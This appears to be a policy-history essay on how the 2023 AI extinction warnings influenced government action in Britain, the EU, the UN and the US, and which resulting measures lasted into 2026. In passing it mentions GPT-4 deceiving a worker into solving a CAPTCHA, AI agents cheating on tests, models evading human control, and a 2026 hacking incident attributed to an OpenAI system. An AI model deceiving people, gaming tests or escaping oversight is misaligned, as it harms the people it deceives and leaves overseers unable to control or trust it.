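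Hinton hadn't signed either. He was 75 and had worked at Google for a decade, and he said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He had no particular law in mind. But he had helped to invent the methods behind ChatGPT, so it was hard to dismiss him as a "celebrity non-expert", the complaint one professional society had made in 2016.

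Altman told the senators that a new agency should license the most capable models and enforce safety standards, with independent audits. The hearing also showed how an official can reinterpret a warning. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, read out Altman's 2015 warning about the threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the pause letter and was also testifying, pointed out that Altman hadn't told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world.

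Two weeks later he signed a much blunter warning. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Gates and Lieu signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not. The organisers wanted to make it easier to discuss the most severe risks and to show how many experts took them seriously. They proposed no measures, which is probably why company heads who had not signed the pause letter signed this statement.

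### Grading the links

A link between a warning and a decision counts as documented here if an official text, or the official responsible, connects the two. It counts as plausible if signatories had access to the people making the decision, or if the measure closely resembles something they had asked for. Otherwise, the only evidence for a link is that the decision came after the warning. Even a documented link can mislead, because politicians often quote eminent people to support what they already wanted to do.

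### London

The link between the 2023 warnings and government policy is best documented in Britain. On the day the pause letter made headlines, the government published a white paper on AI. It proposed splitting responsibility for AI among existing regulators, as Rappler reported in May, with no new regulator for the most powerful models. In April, ministers announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, partly to help Britain build and use such models itself.

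Six days before the Statement on AI Risk appeared, the company heads met Sunak. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Sunak had therefore heard of the idea before the Statement came out, and three of its most important signatories may have introduced him to it in person. When the Statement was published, he shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was looking at it very carefully. On 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Later that month the government put Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had signed the pause letter and published a long essay in April about the race to "God-like AI".

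On 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), Sunak quoted the Statement word for word. He called the danger uncertain and unlikely, and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. But since many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of it, he said, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He then announced the AI Safety Institute as part of his response. A week later, the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* confirmed that Hogarth's taskforce would become the institute, with Hogarth still as chair. The institute would test new models for risks ranging from bias to "humanity losing control of AI completely".

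The link between the Statement and the institute is therefore documented, though the Statement wasn't Sunak's only reason for creating it. He also had an assessment from the intelligence agencies, and he wanted Britain to lead in something. He took only part of the signatories' advice. His policy was "not to rush to regulate", because he didn't see how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. The white paper's approach stayed in place, and the new institute had no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

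At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate on the risks and to meet again, but accepted no binding limits on AI development.

### Brussels and New York

In the European Union, the pause letter had a more direct effect than the Statement. On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament published *A call to action on very powerful AI* (2023). They disagreed with the letter's "more alarmist statements" but accepted its "core message" that AI needed significant political attention. They promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. They also asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a summit.

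These twelve were in a position to keep the first promise because they included the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act. In June the Parliament adopted a version of the Act with duties for developers of foundation models. This link is documented too, but the letter probably only strengthened an existing plan. The negotiators were already working on rules for general-purpose AI when the letter appeared, and the member states had put some into their own version of the Act, which Amnesty International (2023) dates to the previous December. The twelve members also said that public access to powerful AI had prompted them to reflect on their work. Sunak announced his summit seven weeks after they requested one, but only the timing connects the two.

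In her September speech, *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023), von der Leyen quoted the Statement in full to introduce a call for an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. Sunak proposed much the same kind of panel six weeks later, and the Bletchley summit led to an international scientific report chaired by Bengio. Von der Leyen traced the AI Act to a promise she had made before taking office rather than to the Statement.

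On 12 June 2023, the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, said that alarm bells over AI were ringing and that "they are loudest from the developers who designed it" (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*). He wanted people to take the warnings seriously without losing sight of the harm that hate and lies online were already doing. In the questions that followed (Guterres, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*), he announced plans for an advisory body on AI and said he would favour an agency like the one for atomic energy. He also mentioned that the head of OpenAI had recently attended a meeting of his senior managers.

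When Guterres launched the advisory body in October, he began with chatbots, voice cloning and image generators, and with the surreal experience of watching himself give a speech in flawless Chinese, which he doesn't speak (*António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*). Earlier, on 18 July, Britain had used its month in the chair to hold the Security Council's first meeting on AI (UN News, *Guterres calls for AI ‘that bridges divides’, rather than pushing us apart*, 2023). The invited speakers included Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist who had signed the Statement. The warnings clearly gave Guterres an argument, though it is less clear that he needed one.

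### Washington

The White House was slower to take the risk of extinction seriously. On 30 March, a reporter asked Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the pause letter. She replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already dealt with a number of the challenges, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. The same reporter quoted a researcher at MIRI who thought the letter too weak and had written that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". Jean-Pierre and others in the room chuckled, according to The Independent, and the reporter asked, "It sounds crazy, but is it?"

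Biden spoke publicly about AI a few days later, during a meeting with his science advisers. *Biden warns tech execs that they must 'address the risks to society'* (Miller, 2023) reports his remarks on companies' responsibility for their products. A week is a short time to put a new subject on a presidential council's agenda, so the link between the warning and his remarks is one of timing.

By June, President Biden had at least heard the argument about losing control. Two days after the Statement came out, he told graduating Air Force cadets that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office and that some were "very worried" that AI could "overtake human thinking and planning", as the Washington Examiner (2023) reported. He credited a private conversation rather than an open letter. In Biden (2023), *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*,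 he likewise recalled a meeting with his science advisers and the May meeting with company heads, where he had told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to Fox News.

Those executives were at the White House more than three weeks before the Statement came out. They were there because they ran the companies that made the products. So the Statement didn't get them access, though it may have changed what officials were willing to discuss with them afterwards.

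In July seven companies promised the White House to let outside experts test their models, to protect the models from theft and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Many of the promises applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and its competitors, a threshold close to the one in the pause letter. This was also convenient for the companies because it exempted everything they were already selling. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists Meta's president of global affairs among the company leaders Biden named that day, although Meta's leaders hadn't signed the Statement. A link to the warnings is plausible, but the companies could have made the same promises without them.

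The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, proposed the Senate's forums. Musk, Altman, Gates and Mark Zuckerberg all attended the first, where Schumer asked whether government had a role in regulating AI and everyone raised a hand. The warnings may have prompted one of the nine sessions, which dealt with "doomsday scenarios". The others covered subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright, which senators who had used a chatbot might have chosen even without the warnings.

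The most important American measure of the year was Biden's executive order. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The pause letter's signatories had wanted officials to track both large training runs and large clusters. The order defined dangerous models to include those that could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and those that could evade human control through deception.

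Officials nevertheless gave other reasons for the order. In Boak and O'Brien (2023), *Biden signing new AI order*, Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, recalled that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and his dog and hearing how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Biden thought the government had been too slow to deal with social media and didn't want to repeat the mistake. Reed also said that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain had given Biden plenty more to worry about, but he didn't mention either open letter.

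The link between the warnings and the order is therefore plausible but undocumented. It is strongest for the reporting rules and weak for the long sections on discrimination, privacy and workers, which labour and civil rights groups had pressed for. In *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment*, Harris said some of the work began before generative AI "captured global attention".

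### The case for ChatGPT alone

All this is compatible with the letters having hardly mattered. Millions of people, including legislators, were using a new and unsettling product. Blumenthal opened the May hearing by playing remarks that ChatGPT had written, read by a software clone of his voice. He didn't need an open letter to find that disturbing. Like Biden, many senators regretted having done so little about social media, so a hearing on the next big technology was an obvious step.

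Much of the policy work was also already under way. The EU had its bill, the White House had its blueprint, and the US standards agency had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Officials who want to be seen to act on a sudden problem usually use drafts that already exist. The first wave of warnings also supports this explanation, since similar warnings, made without a product to point to, had led to no rules.

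Some governments appear to have regulated chatbots independently of the warnings. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March over OpenAI's handling of personal data and children's access to the chatbot. China published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April and final ones in July. The Future of Life Institute is very unlikely to have prompted either government's action. Even if nobody had signed a public warning, ChatGPT would very probably have led to hearings and at least some rules.

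### What ChatGPT doesn't explain

The Italian and Chinese measures show what governments tend to worry about when they react to a chatbot. Italy worried about privacy and children. China's rules dealt mainly with what chatbots may say, the data that companies train them on and the labelling of their output. Neither government set up a team to find out whether a future model might escape human control. Trying ChatGPT for an afternoon may make someone worry about homework or copywriting jobs, but it is unlikely to lead them to conclude that humanity could die out.

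So the product explains why governments acted in 2023 better than it explains what they chose to act on. Somebody had to bring up extinction, and somebody had to persuade officials that the models to watch were those more powerful than anything on the market. In Britain the change happened within seven months. Ministers had known about ChatGPT for four months when they published a white paper with no special body for frontier models, and by November they had a safety institute for exactly that purpose. (The comparison isn't perfect, because officials had drafted much of the white paper before ChatGPT took off.)

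Governments had other sources of information about AI risk, so the public warnings were not necessarily what persuaded them. OpenAI's public report on GPT-4 described a test in which the model tricked a worker into solving a CAPTCHA for it. Some of the researchers who had been writing proposals since the first wave were also advising governments. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis could make their case to a prime minister in private. Some of this advice would still have reached governments without the open letters.

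The public warnings probably made the advice easier to accept. In March a question about human extinction drew laughter at the White House, but by the autumn von der Leyen and Sunak were using the word "extinction" in prepared speeches, each with a supporting quotation. Ministers who want to spend public money on an outlandish risk need some protection from ridicule, and the signatures of three company heads and the field's most cited scientists provided it. This was roughly what the Statement's organisers had intended. The sequence fits Kingdon's scheme better than Downs's because ChatGPT opened the policy window, specialists had proposals ready, and the warnings influenced which proposals officials took up.

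### Nobody paused

The pause letter failed in its main request, as no laboratory stopped training and no government made one stop. In April Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but he said this to correct an early version of the letter, not to accept its request. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. In July Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, launched his own AI company.

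In September, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected the pause letter to stop the companies, which he said were locked in a "race to the bottom". But in March his organization, the Future of Life Institute, had called a pause its "central hope", adding that the letter might also help to build political will. The institute was pleased with the political results, and in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) it pointed to congressional hearings, meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act. Russell joked that humanity had for years been sending an out-of-office reply to a message from approaching aliens, and had finally read the message. Marcus was less satisfied, having seen plenty of talk and "lots of photo opportunities" but no new laws.

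A year after the letter, the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote in Aguirre (2024), *The Pause Letter*, that the companies had not paused and that "if anything they have sped up". He welcomed the executive order, the Bletchley declaration and the AI Act, which the European Parliament had just passed, but judged that the most powerful systems were still largely ungoverned. The September press release had said that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", although that conversation was already under way in 2014. Aguirre claimed only that the letter had sparked a debate about a pause, and he described the new measures as happening in the same twelve months without crediting the letter for them.

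## Which policies born in 2023 have lasted?

Nearly all the policies introduced in 2023 still exist. The exception is Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Several of the others have changed their name, their subject or both. The table marks a policy's link to the 2023 warnings as "documented" if officials made the connection themselves, and "plausible" if the evidence is indirect.

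| Measure | Origin | Legal force | Later changes | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023; plausible link | Bound federal agencies and made developers report large training runs | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Gone, though a 2026 order revives some of its tasks on a voluntary basis |
| Company promises to the White House | July 2023; plausible link | None | Sixteen companies made fuller promises in Seoul in 2024 | State laws now require some of the same things |
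| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023; plausible link | None over companies | New names in 2025 and 2026 | Open, with $10 million a year and no permanent head |
| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023; documented link | None over companies | New name in 2025 | Open, with about eight times the American budget |
| AI summits | Bletchley Park, November 2023; plausible link | None | Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with less about safety each time | Continuing |
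| International AI Safety Report | Bletchley Park; plausible link | Advisory | Full editions in 2025 and 2026 | Continuing |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Under way before the warnings, which strengthened them | Binding, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover | Applied from August 2025 | In force, and enforceable since August 2026 |

### An order that one signature could end

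The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The White House's formal notice to Congress, *House Document 119-28* (2025), identifies the order that revoked it, whose title begins "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders". That order also revoked dozens of Biden's other actions.

The platform's complaint fits the order's long sections on discrimination much better than its rules on reporting large training runs, but both were revoked because they were in the same document. A narrower order on frontier models might have had a better chance of surviving, though a president revoking his predecessor's orders on his first afternoon in office probably wouldn't read each one closely.

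Biden's officials tried to make the reporting rules more durable. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required developers to report every quarter, but it hadn't finalized it when Biden left office. The Senate's nine AI forums led to a "roadmap" in May 2024 but no statute.

Less than a year and a half after the revocation, Trump signed an AI security order, Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Under it, developers may voluntarily give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other partners get them. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their cyber capabilities. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service notes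 that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, but also sees a shift from safety, such as giving AI human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

The executive order Trump signed was a reduced version of one he had planned to sign on 21 May. He postponed the broader order, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology figures, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that they hadn't published it.

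In one respect, though, Trump's officials have gone further than Biden's did. They required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The US government can evidently get a model withdrawn, but it has no published rule for when it will do so, and the next president could drop the practice as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

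### Two institutes and five names

The British institute survived more easily. Labour kept it after replacing Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it wouldn't deal with bias or freedom of speech. It continued to test frontier models, and that summer it announced a £15 million programme of research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Sunak had set it up to study loss of control, among other risks, so it has kept its purpose as well as its staff. It still can't compel a company to hand over a model. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models, but ministers then postponed the bill more than once.

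The American institute looked much more likely to close, because no statute protected it and the order that had given it much of its work was no longer in force. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept it open but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, attributed the survival of its core mission to support from legislators in both parties, industry groups and the public. MacKenzie was writing for an advocacy group that wanted the institute to survive, but the claim about industry support is easy to believe, because a company that has to deal with the government about dangerous capabilities would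 rather deal with one technical office than several security agencies.

In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, so the name doesn't mean that officials are preparing for machines that far exceed human ability. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre a mandate to make voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also evaluates Chinese and other rival systems, and represents American interests against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. The mandate doesn't mention loss of control, although the centre's staff have written about AI agents that cheat on tests.

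The US centre for AI safety is in poor shape. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Commerce Department hired and fired a director within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move closer to the president's AI staff. Critics told ABC News that this could politicise the findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more money. The centre still produces guidance, including a draft on measuring "uplift", or how much AI adds to what people could do without it, on which NIST is taking comments until February 2027.

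The American institute has therefore lasted in part. It still tests models for some catastrophic risks, but it can't be said to do so with the independence or openness its founders intended.

### From safety to impact

The summits moved even further away from safety. The meeting at Bletchley Park was called the "AI Safety Summit", the one in Paris in February 2025 was the "AI Action Summit", and the one in New Delhi a year later was the "AI Impact Summit". In Paris, Vice President JD Vance told the other governments that the future of AI wouldn't be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing declaration. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI and was not binding. Switzerland is due to host the next summit.

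At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would assess severe risks from their models, and at what level of risk they would refuse to develop or release one. The promise was voluntary, and some companies were late. But it gave legislators a document they could cite, and in 2025 lawmakers in California and New York made frameworks of this kind compulsory.

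The International AI Safety Report, which also came out of the Bletchley summit, has stayed on its original subject. About 100 experts write it under Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by some 30 countries, and the British institute supplies the secretariat. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The United States reportedly declined to back the second edition. The experts review evidence on what AI can do and what might go wrong but don't recommend policies, which must make it easier for governments to keep funding the report. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel on AI, of the kind von der Leyen and Sunak called for in 2023.

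### Brussels keeps its newest rules

The European Union has the strongest rules from the period. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has capabilities at the frontier, which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Its developer must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these requirements and lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers must always consider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

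The EU AI Act's duties for developers of foundation models nearly disappeared before the Act passed. In November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy proposed to let these developers regulate themselves. France had a promising developer, Mistral, which was lobbying hard. The European Parliament's negotiators rejected the proposal, and the compromise in December kept binding duties for the largest models.

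Pressure for delay returned in 2025, when dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause and the Trump administration attacked European rules on technology. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay the requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. The timetable for general-purpose models did not change. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from their developers, fine them and, if necessary, order a model off the market. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

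The high-risk rules, which the Commission had been planning since 2021 to address present harms to ordinary people, are late, while the systemic-risk duties added during the alarm of 2023 took effect on time. This is surprising if existential risk is the weaker political issue. The reasons are probably practical. The high-risk rules affect thousands of businesses and depend on technical standards that weren't ready. The systemic-risk duties apply to perhaps a dozen developers, mostly foreign and rich, and several had already promised to do much of what the duties require.

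### California tries twice

California shows most clearly what advocates have to concede to turn a warning into law. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill's outside sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the Statement on AI Risk. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. Musk said it was a tough call but that the state should probably pass it.

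The Statement's signatories split over the bill, however. OpenAI and Google opposed it, although Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had both signed the Statement's warning about extinction. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, several Democratic members of Congress including Nancy Pelosi, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also opposed it. They argued that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models, particularly open ones that anyone can download and alter.

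Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by cost and size, regardless of their use, and might give the public a false sense of security while smaller models caused harm. He then asked Li and two other academics, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead an expert group on what the state should do instead.

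In their June 2025 report, they recommended that the state protect whistleblowers, collect incident reports, encourage outside checks and get companies to disclose more, an approach they called "trust but verify". Three weeks later Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow their advice, and said so in his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto.

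| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models that take over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
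| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Penalties | Could run to a share of the cost of training, for violations that caused harm | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Notable supporters | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Musk | Anthropic, members of the governor's expert group |
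| Notable opponents | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Technology trade associations |

The important difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 is the main duty each places on companies. Under SB 1047, a state lawyer could have argued that a company should never have released a model. Under SB 53, the lawyer can argue that the company said nothing, lied, or broke its own published rules. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) observes that no California law sets a standard that a frontier model has to meet before release. The industry won further concessions while SB 53 was in the legislature, including the removal of an independent audit requirement (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*).

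*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, makes a respectable case for starting with a disclosure law. It warns that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but that the harm may come first if they wait. A disclosure law is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules later. Cuéllar helped write the study, so it is partly a defence of his own design.

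In its first real test, SB 53 didn't cover a 2026 hacking incident involving an OpenAI system, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The law mostly defines a critical incident by death, injury or catastrophic risk, and breaking into other people's computers may involve none of these. Wiener called the gap a mistake. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory outside verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting, Moses reports. He had vetoed several of these measures two years earlier. Around the start of December the state's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

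### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. As passed, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after the sponsors agreed to bring it close to California's law. The maximum fines fell by 90 percent. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists them as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

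New York's law is still slightly tougher than SB 53. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and the largest must register with a new state office. But the public won't see the incident reports, because the law exempts them from public records requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The statute's list of catastrophic risks includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", wording similar to that of the warning letters.

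New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody knows yet how it will work. The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Illinois has since passed a similar law that includes the yearly outside audit that California had dropped twice.

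### Washington against the states

In May 2025, while the states were writing these laws, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

The wide margin came from opponents with concerns other than extinction. Republican governors objected to losing their powers, attorneys general of both parties wanted to protect consumers, children's groups were angry about chatbots, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was defending musicians from AI imitations. The ban would also have blocked state laws on frontier AI, so Wiener's bill survived partly because of people who had not been thinking about it.

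Trump tried another route in December 2025, with an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that weren't "minimally burdensome" and threatened to withhold broadband money. This time, the administration told officials not to seek preemption of state laws on child safety or data centres. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, suggests that the order may have influenced which subjects states chose. Fourteen laws on companion chatbots had passed by July, in both Republican and Democratic states, while only Illinois was about to join California and New York in regulating frontier models. Brennen also notes that child safety would have been popular anyway.

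An executive order can't cancel a state law. The administration has to persuade a court or Congress, and the privacy group EPIC has contested each of its attempts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The clearest loss so far is Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the act, Pillsbury (2026) reported, and Colorado's legislators, who had been arguing about it for two years, cut it back heavily. The frontier laws remained in place in late 2026.

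In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House put forward a draft bill that would preempt some state AI laws for three years in exchange for federal rules. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump can still veto what they pass. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mix of state laws to continue but considers a federal standard possible.

### What the opposition had going for it

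The change of president explains the end of Biden's order almost by itself. Competition with China, another popular explanation, doesn't fit the dates very well. Trump's party had promised the repeal six months before he revoked the order, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model that shocked American investors on the day he did so. China mattered more afterwards. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) attributes the retreat from the first version of the 2026 order to concern about American competitiveness. The rivalry has also helped the American institute, because Chinese models need testing.

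Lobbying had its clearest effect on state bills, which got weaker from one draft to the next. Election spending mostly came later. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favoured a single national policy and light regulation. It had raised about $125 million by the end of the year. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

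None of this money can explain the veto of SB 1047 or the end of Biden's order, because both came first. It may have frightened legislators elsewhere. A state senator who watched what happened to Bores could reasonably decide to write a chatbot bill instead. But the December order gave senators the same reason to do so, and it's hard to see how to separate the two effects. Musk's political spending in 2024 probably mattered more to the 2023 measures than any other donation, though it had little to do with AI policy. Musk, the most famous signatory of the pause letter, spent more than $250 million on electing Trump, who revoked Biden's order.

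### Form, modesty or friends?

Legal form only partly explains which policies lasted. Biden's order was revoked in a day, whereas repealing the EU's duties would take a majority of the Parliament and most of the member states. But the American institute is still open without a statute, and Colorado has given up most of the statute it passed.

Modest demands help a bill to pass. SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author, the same governor and the same computing threshold, but only SB 53, which required less, became law. The comparison isn't clean, since the expert report and Anthropic's endorsement came between the governor's two decisions. Modest demands also don't protect a measure once it is in force. Biden's reporting rule required less of companies than SB 53 does and ended within fifteen months, while the EU's duties are more demanding than either and have survived.

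Support from people who hadn't signed the warnings fits the record better. The British institute had the support of both main parties, and the American one had the support of the companies it tests. SB 53 was backed by a group led in part by an opponent of the earlier bill. Since then, even a paper from the business-friendly American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), has called mandated transparency "the right starting point". Biden's order had many supporters, but nearly all were on the side that lost the election. This is a judgement, because there are too few cases to test it. Legal form clearly matters too, since it determines how many elections a measure's opponents have to win to undo it.

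The warnings did most for the measures with the least legal force, namely the British institute, the summits and the scientific report. The EU's duties are the strongest, but negotiators were working on them before the pause letter appeared. SB 53 is the best candidate for a binding law that wouldn't exist without the warnings. Its predecessor came from the organisation that wrote the Statement, and a law about models escaping control is hard to explain by ChatGPT alone. But that earlier bill failed despite support from Hinton, Bengio and Musk, and Newsom signed SB 53 after a panel he had chosen advised him on what to ask for.

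## Did the warnings of 2025 and 2026 follow the same course?

On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, US senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the federal government test the most advanced AI models for loss of control and other dangers. A year later they were still pressing for a vote. By then more than a hundred House Democrats wanted the speaker to cancel the election recess and legislate on AI, and the president was calling the danger a hoax.

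### A hearing, a book and a statement

In June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Members spent much of it discussing how to beat China, but several also asked what would happen if nobody could control the winning system. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, wondered whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could leave the world facing an independent AI. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be aligned with human values. AGI usually means AI that roughly matches human abilities in all areas.

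*Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compared the new mood to that of spring 2023 but called it "more grounded, more action-oriented, and more durable". It acknowledged that this might be wishful thinking, since Congress seemed about to stop the states from regulating AI. The hearing led to no law, but some of the members who spoke stayed with the subject. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had asked about AI that automates AI research, later co-sponsored a bill requiring a "kill switch". Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who had raised outside checks on safety, later planned a ban on self-improving AI.

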